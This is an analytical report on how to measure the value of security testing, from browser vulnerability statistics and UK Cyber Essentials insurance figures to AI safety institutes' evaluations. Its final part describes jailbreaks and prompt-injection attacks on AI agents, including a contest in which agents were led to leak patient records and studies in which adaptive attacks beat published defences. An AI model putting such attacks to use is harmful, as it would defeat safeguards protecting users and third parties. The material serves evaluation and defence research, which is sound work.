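Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and the reporters had more than six times as long to find each flaw before it was fixed. Yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues concluded that the flaws in stable releases are harder to find because testers have already removed many of the easy ones during development. If so, testing makes attackers' work harder, although the study did not measure this directly.

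Rediscovery was most likely in the first few days after a report, then quickly became unlikely but remained possible for a long time. This pattern suggests a limited number of easy flaws and a larger number that can stay hidden for years. It could explain why Rescorla disagreed with Ozment and Schechter, since people may deplete the easy flaws while hardly reducing the number of hard ones. Rescorla had suggested something similar to explain how rediscovery could happen without visible depletion.

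Atefi and colleagues also looked at real attacks, but could identify only 37 exploited vulnerabilities in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. All of the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outside reports. In Firefox, about 63% of the exploited flaws were rated critical, compared with 26% of outside reports. XPConnect, the part of Firefox with the most exploited flaws, rarely appeared in outside reports. A bounty could therefore pay for many real flaws that attackers seldom exploit. But the researchers acknowledge that, with so few exploited flaws, these differences may not hold for other products or even for later versions of these browsers.

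### Exploited vulnerabilities in 2026

VulnCheck keeps its own list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which is longer than CISA's. Garrity found that VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to the list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published CVE records grew by 45% over the same period. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities therefore fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

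He also matched the list against 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, and he concluded that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others. Anthropic's Glasswing findings had led to 126 CVE records by then, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws.

VulnCheck sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use. A low ratio helps its business, because customers have more reason to pay for help deciding which flaws to fix first if only a few in a hundred matter. The numbers may still be right, but they depend on where the company and its sources look. For example, Garrity links the rise in exploited vulnerabilities since 2024 to security firms that began registering many more flaws in plugins for WordPress, a system for running websites.

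The 1.4% and the 1.3% also measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of one group of flaws that attackers have exploited so far. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited, many of them years old, divided by the number of records published in the same six months. If publishers issued twice as many records, this ratio would halve at once, even if attackers eventually exploited just as large a share of the new flaws as before.

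Evidence of exploitation often appears late. The full version of Garrity's report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), covers 495 vulnerabilities. For 148 of them, the evidence came more than a year after the flaw was published, and only 191, or 39%, had evidence within 31 days. Many of the AI-found flaws were very new when Garrity counted them. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that none of the main AI search programmes ran for the whole half-year, and that Microsoft's and OpenAI's began only in May. If the 14 exploited flaws are also 39% of the eventual number, the total will be about 36, or 3.4% of the 1,061. This estimate is rough because some of the flaws had been public for more than a month and new flaws may follow a different pattern.

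The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the median can also fall because they have more new vulnerabilities to choose from. For 23% of the 495 vulnerabilities, the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier. Where attacks began before a fix existed, the fix could only limit further damage.

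### Two explanations for a low exploitation rate

A low exploitation rate could mean that vendors fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) argues that when vendors find flaws in their own products, attackers never reach the ones that have been patched. That is too strong, since users still have to install the patch, but early fixes probably do prevent some attacks. The low rate could also mean that attackers would have ignored nearly all of these flaws anyway, in which case the fixes prevented very few attacks.

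The exploitation rate can't settle whether fixing flaws reduces attacks. For flaws that developers have disclosed and fixed, it estimates q, but the benefit also depends on p. Suppose developers had fixed all 1,061 AI-found flaws and q was 1.3%. If p was 5%, attackers would have exploited about 53 of the flaws without the fixes, so the fixes prevented about 39 from being exploited. If p was also 1.3%, the fixes prevented none. Garrity would have counted 14 exploited flaws in both cases.

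To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what happens to flaws when the fix is missing. VulnCheck's decoys, real systems that it leaves vulnerable on the internet to see who attacks them, provide some of this evidence. The decoys recorded attacks through four of the 14 exploited AI-found flaws. Calculating a rate also requires the number of AI-found flaws in the decoys. Even that rate could be lower than p, because attackers may lose interest in a flaw once most of their real targets have installed the fix.

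### When attackers switch to another flaw

Even an accurate value of p − q may overstate the number of attacks that a fix prevents, because an attacker who can no longer use one flaw may break into the same company through another. The factor n in the router example allows for this.

Suppose that a product has 40 flaws, that an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one, and that any one of them is enough to break in. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. The table shows how it falls as the developer fixes more flaws:

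| Flaws fixed | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 87% |
| 10 | 30 | 79% |
| 20 | 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% |

The first ten fixes lower the chance by about 9 percentage points and the last ten by 40. A programme that fixes a quarter of the flaws in many products may therefore prevent fewer break-ins than one that fixes nearly all the flaws in a few. If the roughly 40 flaws left in OpenBSD's original version were all usable in this way, an attacker would still have had many to choose from after seven years of fixes. But many flaws are useless on their own, and some are much easier to find than others.

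There is little direct evidence on whether attackers switch to other flaws when one is fixed. Attacks through a flaw eventually decline after its disclosure, but Rescorla wrote in 2004 that nobody knew whether this was because fewer machines were vulnerable or because attackers had moved on to newer flaws. He thought both played a part. Garrity's figures are consistent with switching. About 200 of the vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, in line with his figures for 2024 and 2025, even though publishers had issued far more records. The number may have held steady because attackers can only work on a limited number of flaws at a time and choose the best ones available. If so, a fix mainly changes which flaws they choose.

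Switching still takes attackers time. Ablon and Bogart found that developing an exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found a usable flaw. A criminal who depends on one borrowed exploit may have to give up when it stops working. A well-funded group with 100 flaws in reserve would lose about six in a year at RAND's rate, and could probably replace them.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

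Developers can make it harder for attackers to switch to another flaw by removing an entire class of flaw, including the ones nobody has found yet. The best-known example is memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't. These errors are common in programs written in C and C++, while languages such as Rust prevent most of them. In Atefi and colleagues' data, one kind of memory error was the most common type of exploited flaw in both Chromium and Firefox. Rescorla criticised only the routine publication of new flaws of known types. He thought research into new classes of flaw, and into defences against attack, might well be worthwhile.

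Google has tried this approach in Android by writing more of the new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code in place. According to posts on its security blog, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The two figures support each other. The share could have fallen just because other flaws became more common, but that would not explain the fall in the number. If people had searched less for flaws of all kinds, the number could have fallen, but the share would not have changed so much. Neither figure measures how many attacks on Android users succeeded.

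Developers can also make a class of flaw less dangerous without removing it. OpenBSD's developers added tools that detect some kinds of memory corruption and made the layout of memory harder to predict. Ozment and Schechter noted that such changes improve security without reducing the number of flaws that people find and report, so a count of fixes does not measure the improvement.

The benefit of removing memory errors varies between products. Stenberg estimates that they cause only a small minority of curl's confirmed vulnerabilities. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small informal analysis, attributes most of OpenBSD's security bugs to other causes and warns against applying one organisation's results to another. A third of the exploited vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026 were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress plugins. Developers write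 these plugins mainly in PHP, which already prevents most memory errors, so rewriting them in Rust would do little to stop these attacks.

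## Comparing organisations that were tested with those that were not

Researchers usually estimate a testing programme's impact by comparing break-ins or losses at organisations that took part with those at similar organisations that did not. Governments often lack this kind of evidence. According to *Counting the costs* (2025), a report from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, policymakers can't compare how well different measures reduce harm, and rely heavily on intuition, anecdote and proxies.

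### Before and after

The simplest design compares an organisation's record before and after a programme, so it credits the programme with changes that had other causes. For example, *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three campaigns to warn about name servers that let strangers change where a web address leads. The researchers report that the campaigns led to fixes for 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable servers. These totals include servers that their owners would have replaced or reconfigured anyway. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) found that 23% of a group of vulnerable WordPress sites stopped being vulnerable within about a month, although nobody had warned their owners.

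The timing of the repairs is better evidence than the totals. Repairs sped up after the second round of emails, and a general trend would be unlikely to change in just those days.

A before-and-after comparison of national totals can also understate a programme's effect when few organisations take part. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* noted that the UK government was praising Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, while attacks there were at record highs. Only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held the certificate. Even if certification had stopped every attack on them, the national total would probably have changed very little.

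### Matched comparisons

Comparing participants with non-participants over the same period avoids this problem but introduces selection bias, because organisations usually choose whether to seek testing. Those that do may already be safer than the rest, which makes testing look more useful than it is. They may also have more to lose or attract more attackers, as banks do, which makes testing look less useful than it is.

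Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, reviewed empirical studies of cyber harm. They show that simple comparisons can give absurd results, in which firms that spend more on security or apply updates are compromised more often. Their causal model also includes threat (roughly, how hard attackers try) and exposure (how much attackers can reach). Researchers can't observe these factors directly, so they have to infer them from several indicators.

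An invented example shows how threat alone can reverse a result. Of 2,000 organisations, half are attractive targets, and most of those pay for testing:

| | Tested | Break-ins | Untested | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive targets | 800 | 64 (8%) | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Other organisations | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 12 (1.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 66 (6.6%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

Testing cuts the rate of break-ins by a third in both kinds of organisation, yet tested organisations overall have nearly twice as many break-ins as untested ones. Matching avoids this misleading result by comparing each tested organisation with untested ones of similar size, industry and level of threat.

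Woods and Böhme found that once studies account for threat and exposure, indicators of security help explain which organisations are compromised, especially when a study uses several indicators. This is encouraging for security measures in general, but it is not evidence about outside testing.

The necessary data are hard to collect. *A New Approach to Quantifying Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* combines records of vulnerabilities, attempted email attacks, precautions and actual breaches for slightly under 1,000 small and medium UK firms. The attempted attacks provide a rough measure of threat. However, the data are cross-sectional, so it can be hard to tell whether a firm took a precaution before a breach or because of it. Matching also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how seriously a firm's managers take security.

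### Insurance claims by Cyber Essentials holders

Insurers' data measure harm more directly than counts of fixes do, because a claim normally means that an organisation lost money. The best-known figures concern Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that the UK government launched in 2014. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the ordinary certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. Only the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes independent testing. Of the 31,294 organisations that earned a certificate in the year to February 2024, 9,905 also reached the higher level.

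NCSC's 2023 annual review suggested, based on claims from 2022, that Cyber Essentials certificate holders made 80% fewer insurance claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. In October 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, gave a higher figure of 92%. In her speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, she said the UK government had always believed that the scheme improved security and "can now prove that it does".

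The comparison is a reasonable start, since organisations with the same policy have the same cover. But it doesn't prove that the certificate caused the difference. Imagine that careful firms make a claim in 0.5% of years and careless firms in 5%, and that the certificate has no effect on either. If 95% of certificate holders are careful but only 30% of other firms are, the claim rates are:

- certificate holders: 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.725%
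- other firms: 0.30 × 0.5% + 0.70 × 5% = 3.65%

Certificate holders then make 80% fewer claims, as NCSC reported, even though the certificate does nothing in this example. Selection would have to be stronger to produce 92%, because at these rates even a group made up entirely of careful firms would make just 90% fewer claims than one made up entirely of careless firms. The certificate probably does prevent some claims, since its controls block common attacks, but we can't tell how many from the insurance figures.

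Clark compared the likelihood of a claim, but the UK government later said in a press release that certificate holders made "92% fewer insurance claims" and that this is "proving it works". If this figure compared total claims, it would mean little. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations hold a certificate, so they would make far fewer claims than everyone else even if certification had no effect.

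Insurers could learn about the effect of testing itself by comparing holders of the Plus certificate with holders of the ordinary one. Both groups have promised the same five controls, but only Plus holders have had an outsider check them. Plus holders tend to be larger organisations, so the comparison would have to adjust for size.

### The government's own evaluation

On the day of Clark's speech, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), an independent evaluation of the scheme by the research company Pye Tait. The company surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate.

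The evaluators did not try to measure the effect on successful attacks, because an organisation may suffer them rarely or never and may be reluctant to disclose those it does suffer. They relied on other measures, mainly what organisations thought about their own security. For example, 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protect against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security, and the evaluators suspected overconfidence. The report also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities, but that figure does not show what share of break-ins the controls would prevent.

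Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they were right, the scheme gave them a certificate but changed little else for them. The evaluators offered two other explanations, that these organisations may care more about security to begin with or may overestimate what they would have done.

The two surveys were not fully comparable either. Certificate holders answered online, through a link the scheme's operator distributed, while nearly all the others answered by telephone. People often give different answers to an interviewer than to a web form, and satisfied customers may be more willing to respond to the operator.

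Clark also claimed that organisations which require their suppliers to hold the certificate "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The evaluation only weakly supports this. Among certificate holders, 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### When better detection looks like more harm

Even a well-matched comparison can go wrong if the two groups differ in how many of their break-ins they notice. Roughly,

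reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

Testing can raise the share of break-ins that an organisation detects, because a tester may find traces of an earlier one or advise keeping better logs. In DSIT's survey, 64% of certificate holders agreed that certification made them better able to identify a common attack. They also rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held a certificate.

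A hypothetical group of 10,000 untested organisations has 200 break-ins a year. The victims detect 40% of them and disclose all they detect, so the records show 80. A similar group of tested organisations has only 150 break-ins but detects 60%, so the records show 90. Actual break-ins are 25% lower in the tested group, but reported ones are 12.5% higher. To compare the groups' actual break-ins, an evaluator would have to use incidents that are hard to miss, such as an attack that shuts down the whole company, or estimate the share detected in each group.

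Differences in disclosure can cause the opposite error. A company that advertises its certificate has more reason to keep a break-in quiet, and its silence would make the scheme look more effective than it is.

### Staggered introduction

If organisations join a programme at different times, those still waiting can serve as the comparison group. Both groups chose or were chosen to take part, so they are likely to be more alike than participants and outsiders. The researcher compares how much each group's outcomes changed, rather than their levels.

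Suppose the break-in rate among organisations tested early falls from 4% in the year before testing to 3% in the year after. Over the same two years, the rate among those still waiting to be tested rises from 3% to 3.5%. Comparing the early group before and after testing gives a benefit of 1 percentage point, and comparing the two groups in the second year gives half a point. But if the early group's rate would also have risen by half a point without testing, to 4.5%, the programme lowered it by 1.5 points.

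The estimate is wrong if the two groups would have followed different trends without the programme. This is likely when organisations join because they have just had a break-in. A more normal year often follows an unusually bad one, so their break-in rate would probably have fallen anyway.

The comparison is better when someone other than the organisation sets the date of its assessment. Since 2014 the UK government has required Cyber Essentials for certain central government contracts, and 35% of the certificate holders in DSIT's survey gave such requirements as their main reason for first getting certified. A researcher could compare suppliers whose contracts came up for renewal early with similar suppliers whose contracts came up later. The second group would probably have certified later because of their renewal dates rather than because they cared less about security.

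### Randomised experiments with warnings

Random assignment deals with selection most thoroughly. If a lottery decides who takes part, careful organisations and attractive targets will be equally common in both groups, apart from chance differences.

Researchers have run several such experiments with warnings about known flaws. They scan the internet for vulnerable systems, warn a random selection of the owners, and keep scanning to see who fixes the flaw. An early experiment tested warnings about Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory. Researchers randomly split 4,648 network contacts, responsible for about 213,000 vulnerable machines, into two halves. They warned one half on 28 April, three weeks after the flaw became public, and the other on 7 May.

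Stock and colleagues later studied 44,790 vulnerable websites. All but 925 ran WordPress, and those 925 had a flaw that let attackers run their own code in a visitor's browser. The researchers warned four-fifths of the owners by various routes and used the rest as a control group.

| Flaw | Period | Fixed without a warning | Fixed after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 8 days | 26.8% | 39.5% |
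| WordPress flaws | About a month | 23.3% | 25.1–26.5% |
| Browser code flaw | About a month | 2.2% | 8.6–16.8% |

The Heartbleed figures are the share of contacts who patched at least one machine, and the other figures are shares of websites. About 57% of contacts in each Heartbleed group had begun to patch within a couple of weeks of the second round of warnings, so an early warning brought some repairs forward.

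Warnings made little difference for WordPress because many owners were installing updates anyway. The most effective method, writing to the registered owner of the web address, led to 13.8% more repairs than in the control group, a difference of about 3 in every 100 sites. Warnings had more effect for the browser flaw because owners probably did not know they had a problem and no automatic update existed. Part of that effect was luck, as nine of the warned sites shared a faulty component whose repair fixed all of them at once, and none of the control sites happened to use it. Without those nine, the share fixed among all warned sites would still have been about 11%, compared with 2.2% in the control group.

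Stock and colleagues also found that when an owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports demonstrably reached anyone. Better delivery would probably fix fewer than 40% of sites because of selection bias, since owners who open a security warning from a stranger are probably more conscientious than those who don't.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, warned thousands of network contacts about three problems: industrial control systems open to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers were using to flood other networks with traffic. A detailed email sent directly to the network's contact worked best. After two weeks, the share of contacts who had fixed at least one machine was three times as high as in the control group for industrial systems. For firewalls, it was 2.4 times as high as in the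 comparison, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had to warn everyone and so compared the machines with their own behaviour before the warnings.

The best warnings raised the share of contacts that acted by about 11 percentage points, and at most 18% acted in total. Many of those that acted fixed only some of their machines. Reminders made no difference, nor did warnings about the servers used in flooding attacks. A repaired machine looked the same in the scans as one that had gone offline or changed its address, but machines in the control group also went offline or changed address, so this should not have biased the comparison much.

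Later experiments have tried to improve the warnings. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) compared letters with emails and left 304 recipients unwarned for a month as a control group. Letters worked better. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) notes that earlier studies usually found more repairs among warned owners, but criticises a small trial of letters, telephone calls and social media for spreading 364 messages over ten groups. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues studied a more forceful measure, in which an internet provider quarantines a customer's vulnerable system until the customer fixes it. They chose it because it is difficult to reach the right person by ordinary means and then to get that person to act.

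These experiments also have trouble keeping the groups separate. One administrator in Stock and colleagues' study received a warning about one website and fixed several. If some of those were in the control group, the warning would look less effective than it was. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) adds that recipients may change their behaviour if they discover they are in an experiment. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes a trial among online advertising companies in which the researchers did not warn the control companies until the end, partly because those companies might have alerted business partners in the other group. Leaving people exposed to a known flaw is ethically uncomfortable, so experimenters keep the delay in warning the control group short, which also leaves little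 time for attacks to happen.

These experiments all measured whether owners fixed the flaw, not whether they suffered fewer attacks or losses. The experiments are good evidence that a report can cause a fix, and that many reports do not.

### The number of organisations needed

Serious incidents are rare, so a trial that measured them would have to be very large. Suppose that 2.0% of untested organisations have an incident each year and that testing lowers this to 1.5%. The number needed in each group is approximately

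n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to two common choices: a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting the difference if it is real. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

With 10,800 organisations in each group, we would expect 216 incidents without testing and 162 with it. The difference of 54 is about 2.8 times its typical random variation of about 19. With only 1,000 in each group, we would expect 20 and 15 incidents, and the trial would have about a 13% chance of detecting the benefit. We would learn very little about whether testing works from a null result in such a trial.

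Smaller effects need much larger trials, because halving the difference between groups roughly quadruples the number of organisations needed. If a warning leads an extra 11% of organisations to fix a flaw, as in Li and colleagues' best case, and every incident comes through that flaw, the incident rate falls only from 2.0% to 1.78%. Detecting this would take about 60,000 organisations in each group, which helps to explain why researchers measure repairs instead.

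A study needs fewer organisations if it measures a more common outcome. The UK government says that half of small businesses suffered a breach or attack in the past year. A study could detect a fall of a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%, with about 240 businesses in each group. But this outcome includes attacks that did no damage, so a programme could prevent most serious losses and hardly change the percentage.

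Few testing programmes are large enough for a study to detect the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. NIAP had evaluated only 127 products by 2006, although each may have had many customers whose incidents a researcher could have counted. Cyber Essentials has enough certificate holders, but a study would need comparable incident records for them and a similar number of uncertified organisations.

### The example of car crash tests

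Researchers have checked car crash tests against real outcomes by comparing cars' ratings with deaths on the road. This is possible because deaths are hard to hide, the authorities record which model the victim was in, and vehicle registrations show how many of each model are in use. Researchers still have to allow for differences in weight, mileage and drivers, since a cautious driver may be more likely to buy a highly rated car. They can partly do this by studying collisions between two cars with different ratings, because both cars are in the same crash. The comparison also requires poorly rated cars on the road. A security certificate that a product either has or lacks provides much less to compare, especially if every evaluated product passes, as NIAP reported in 2004. To validate such a certificate, researchers would need to know which organisations use each product, how often attackers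 break in through it, and how similar products without the certificate perform.

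## What AI evaluation bodies count and what a fix means for a model

AI evaluators have no outcome measure comparable to road deaths to check their tests against. They mostly describe their effect by how many models they have tested and how many vulnerabilities they have found.

### The UK institute's review of 2025

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten achievements, two of which include counts of vulnerabilities. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse had "revealed dozens of vulnerabilities". These included new universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. A competition with Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests to attack AI models, had "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities across sectors". The review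 also reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, a running total that includes earlier years.

Beaumont also claims that AISI "helped fix critical vulnerabilities", but he does not say how many fixes there were or how many of the dozens were critical.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". He is quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which covers AISI's first trends report. The report found that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Developers may well have fixed everything AISI reported to them, but their models still had other weaknesses.

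### What the 62,000 "vulnerabilities" were

The competition's own paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), instead calls the 62,000 successful "elicitations" of policy violations, meaning successful attempts.

The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents (models that can use tools such as databases and payment systems) in 44 simulated settings. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000 made an agent break its rules. If ten people used the same trick on the same agent, they added ten to the total.

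The total depends heavily on the unit:

| What someone counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 |
| Successful attempts | Just over 62,000 |
| Attacks that the researchers selected for a later benchmark | 4,700 |
| Pairs of one model and one scenario with at least one success | 968 |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 44 |
| Models with at least one success | 22 |

The figure of 968 is 22 × 44, because every model failed in every scenario. Each model-scenario pair accounts for an average of about 64 of the 62,000 successes. The figure of 4,700 mostly reflects a sampling rule rather than the number of distinct attacks. The researchers took up to five good attacks for each pair, so the maximum was 4,840.

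None of these numbers counts distinct flaws, whereas a single CVE record covers every product that shares a faulty library. The models in the contest also seem to share weaknesses, since attacks designed for one often worked on others, especially those from the same developer. One common strategy worked in some form on every model and in every scenario. If a single weakness explains this, it would appear in all 968 pairs, and a count by cause would be far lower than 968. But nobody can identify the shared fault in a model the way an engineer can identify a faulty library.

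The contest rules also pushed the total up. Part of the $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of successful breaks, so participants who found a working attack had a reason to reuse it. An automated judge made the first decision on each attempt, and participants could appeal to AISI's experts. They were unlikely to appeal against a wrong decision in their favour, so some of the 62,000 may be false alarms. The researchers used a stricter judge when choosing attacks for the benchmark.

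The success rate depends on what the successes are divided by and on the mix of attacks. The paper divides by user sessions and reports 12.7%, while dividing by attempts gives 3.4%. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks placed in material the agent reads succeeded in 27.1%. With equal numbers of both kinds, the overall rate would have been about 16%, with no change in the models.

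In the contest, all 22 models failed in all 44 scenarios. This is stronger evidence than the count of 62,000 successful attacks because it does not depend on how often people repeated an attack. But the agents used simulated tools, so no attack harmed a real patient or customer.

### What developers say they fixed

The US counterpart of AISI has changed its name twice. In August 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the agreements also covered work on reducing risks. The institute then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports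 that the administration planned in October 2026 to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House.

The clearest claims about fixes come from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer for the user. OpenAI said it had fixed both within one business day. The flaws were in conventional software, but the full attack also involved misleading the model. OpenAI also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to changes in the product, and others to changes in monitoring or more training for the filters.

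Anthropic described similar work with both institutes in the same month. It responded to one universal jailbreak by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking that particular attack. A redesign like this would count as one fix, the same as a patch for a single attack.

The companies chose what to disclose in these accounts, which don't include the number of reports that led to no change. But the accounts do show that joint testing caused some changes, which AISI's figures alone don't show.

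### Three ways to fix a model

A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can change it. If the router from the earlier example skips its login page because of one missing check, adding the check closes the hole, and other programmers can read the new line to see why. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and that behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Because there is no faulty line to correct, developers use other kinds of fix.

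A developer can retrain the model on examples of the attack paired with the response it wants. If this goes well, the model also learns to resist similar attacks. But retraining can also change unrelated behaviour. For example, the model may start refusing harmless questions. The developer can find out what changed only by testing.

Developers can also add a filter, usually a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. A filter is quicker to change than the main model and can be added without changing it, but it can also block ordinary users' harmless requests. If a service gets 10 million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, it blocks 50,000 a day. A developer under pressure to reduce that number may loosen the filter and let through some attacks that it had blocked.

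The third option is to restrict access. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it made the model refuse worrying cybersecurity requests from ordinary users but allowed them for people it had vetted. The weakness stays in the model, but fewer people can reach it. This is a little like what the vendors did when they removed a flawed feature from a NIAP evaluation, except that they still shipped the feature to everyone.

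A single report can lead to all three. In an annual total of "mitigations", these could count as one fix or three, and a filter that blocks 30 reported jailbreaks could count as one or 30. The CVE programme's unit, the independently fixable vulnerability, doesn't help much when one round of training affects many weaknesses at once.

A fix should block the reported attack and close variants of it, and it should still work in the next version of the model. Suppose that testers report 20 jailbreaks and the developer blocks them all. The developer could correctly report that it fixed 100% of the jailbreaks. But a retest with five variants of each finds that 60 of the 100 variants work, and eight of the original 20 jailbreaks work again on the next model.

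### Retesting the reported attack

Checking that the reported attack now fails is the easiest of these tests, but outsiders can't always do even that. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

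The public record of this case therefore contains one finding, one confirmed vulnerability and one fix that the original tester never verified. OpenAI's statement may be true, but read literally it covers only attacks that somebody had already verified, so it is little evidence about new ones. Transformer accepts that the updated safeguards may be robust and that OpenAI has other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning accounts, but objects that the public has only the company's word.

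A retest is also less conclusive for a model than for ordinary software, because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. An attack that fails once may work on the tenth try. If an attack has failed n times in a row, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result (at the usual 95% level) is about

3 / n

A run of 100 failures does not rule out a success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97^100), unless the developer bans the account first. A company that wants to rule out rates above 0.1% needs about 3,000 failures in a row for each attack.

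In Gray Swan's benchmark, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after a single query, and most did so in nearly all of them after ten. The queries came from attacks that had already succeeded in the contest, so the rates overstate what a newcomer would achieve.

### Variants and attackers who adapt

A developer could pass the retest by blocking the exact wording of the reported attack. An attacker would then change the wording, as the router's attacker did by switching to capital letters. In the Gray Swan data, some attacks needed only small changes to work for a different goal or on a different model. One of them succeeded in 58%, 50% and 45% of the scenarios on three Google models, and in 33% on models from two other developers. Blocking it only in the scenario where somebody reported it would have left most of the others open.

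The hardest version of this test uses an attacker who knows the defence and revises the attack until it works. Researchers often test a new defence only against a fixed set of old attacks that weren't designed to beat it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), Zhan and colleagues got past all eight AI agent defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences and had attack success rates above 90% against most of them. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were close to zero for most of the 12.

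The original figures were probably accurate for the attacks tested, but they were poor forecasts of what a determined attacker would do. A count of fixes has the same problem if the only evidence for each fix is that an old attack stopped working.

These experiments may still understate how well commercial products resist attacks. Many of the defences were research prototypes tested one at a time, and the attackers often had unlimited attempts. A company can combine several defences and suspend a user who keeps triggering its filters. In the trends report, AISI's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in the newer models, compared with minutes in earlier ones, so some protections have improved, though none has stopped every attack.

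A fair retest of a fix to a model would give the original tester the repaired system and a fixed amount of time to get around the repair. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on release. AISI had no proper chance to retest GPT-5.5 after the fixes.

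### Protection in the next model version

In ordinary software, a fix normally stays in the code unless somebody removes it, and programmers can keep a test to detect the flaw if it returns. A new AI model may come from a new round of training, and then developers have to train the protection in again. They can keep a filter that runs outside the model, but it may not suit the new model's abilities. For example, a filter built for text can miss requests in images.

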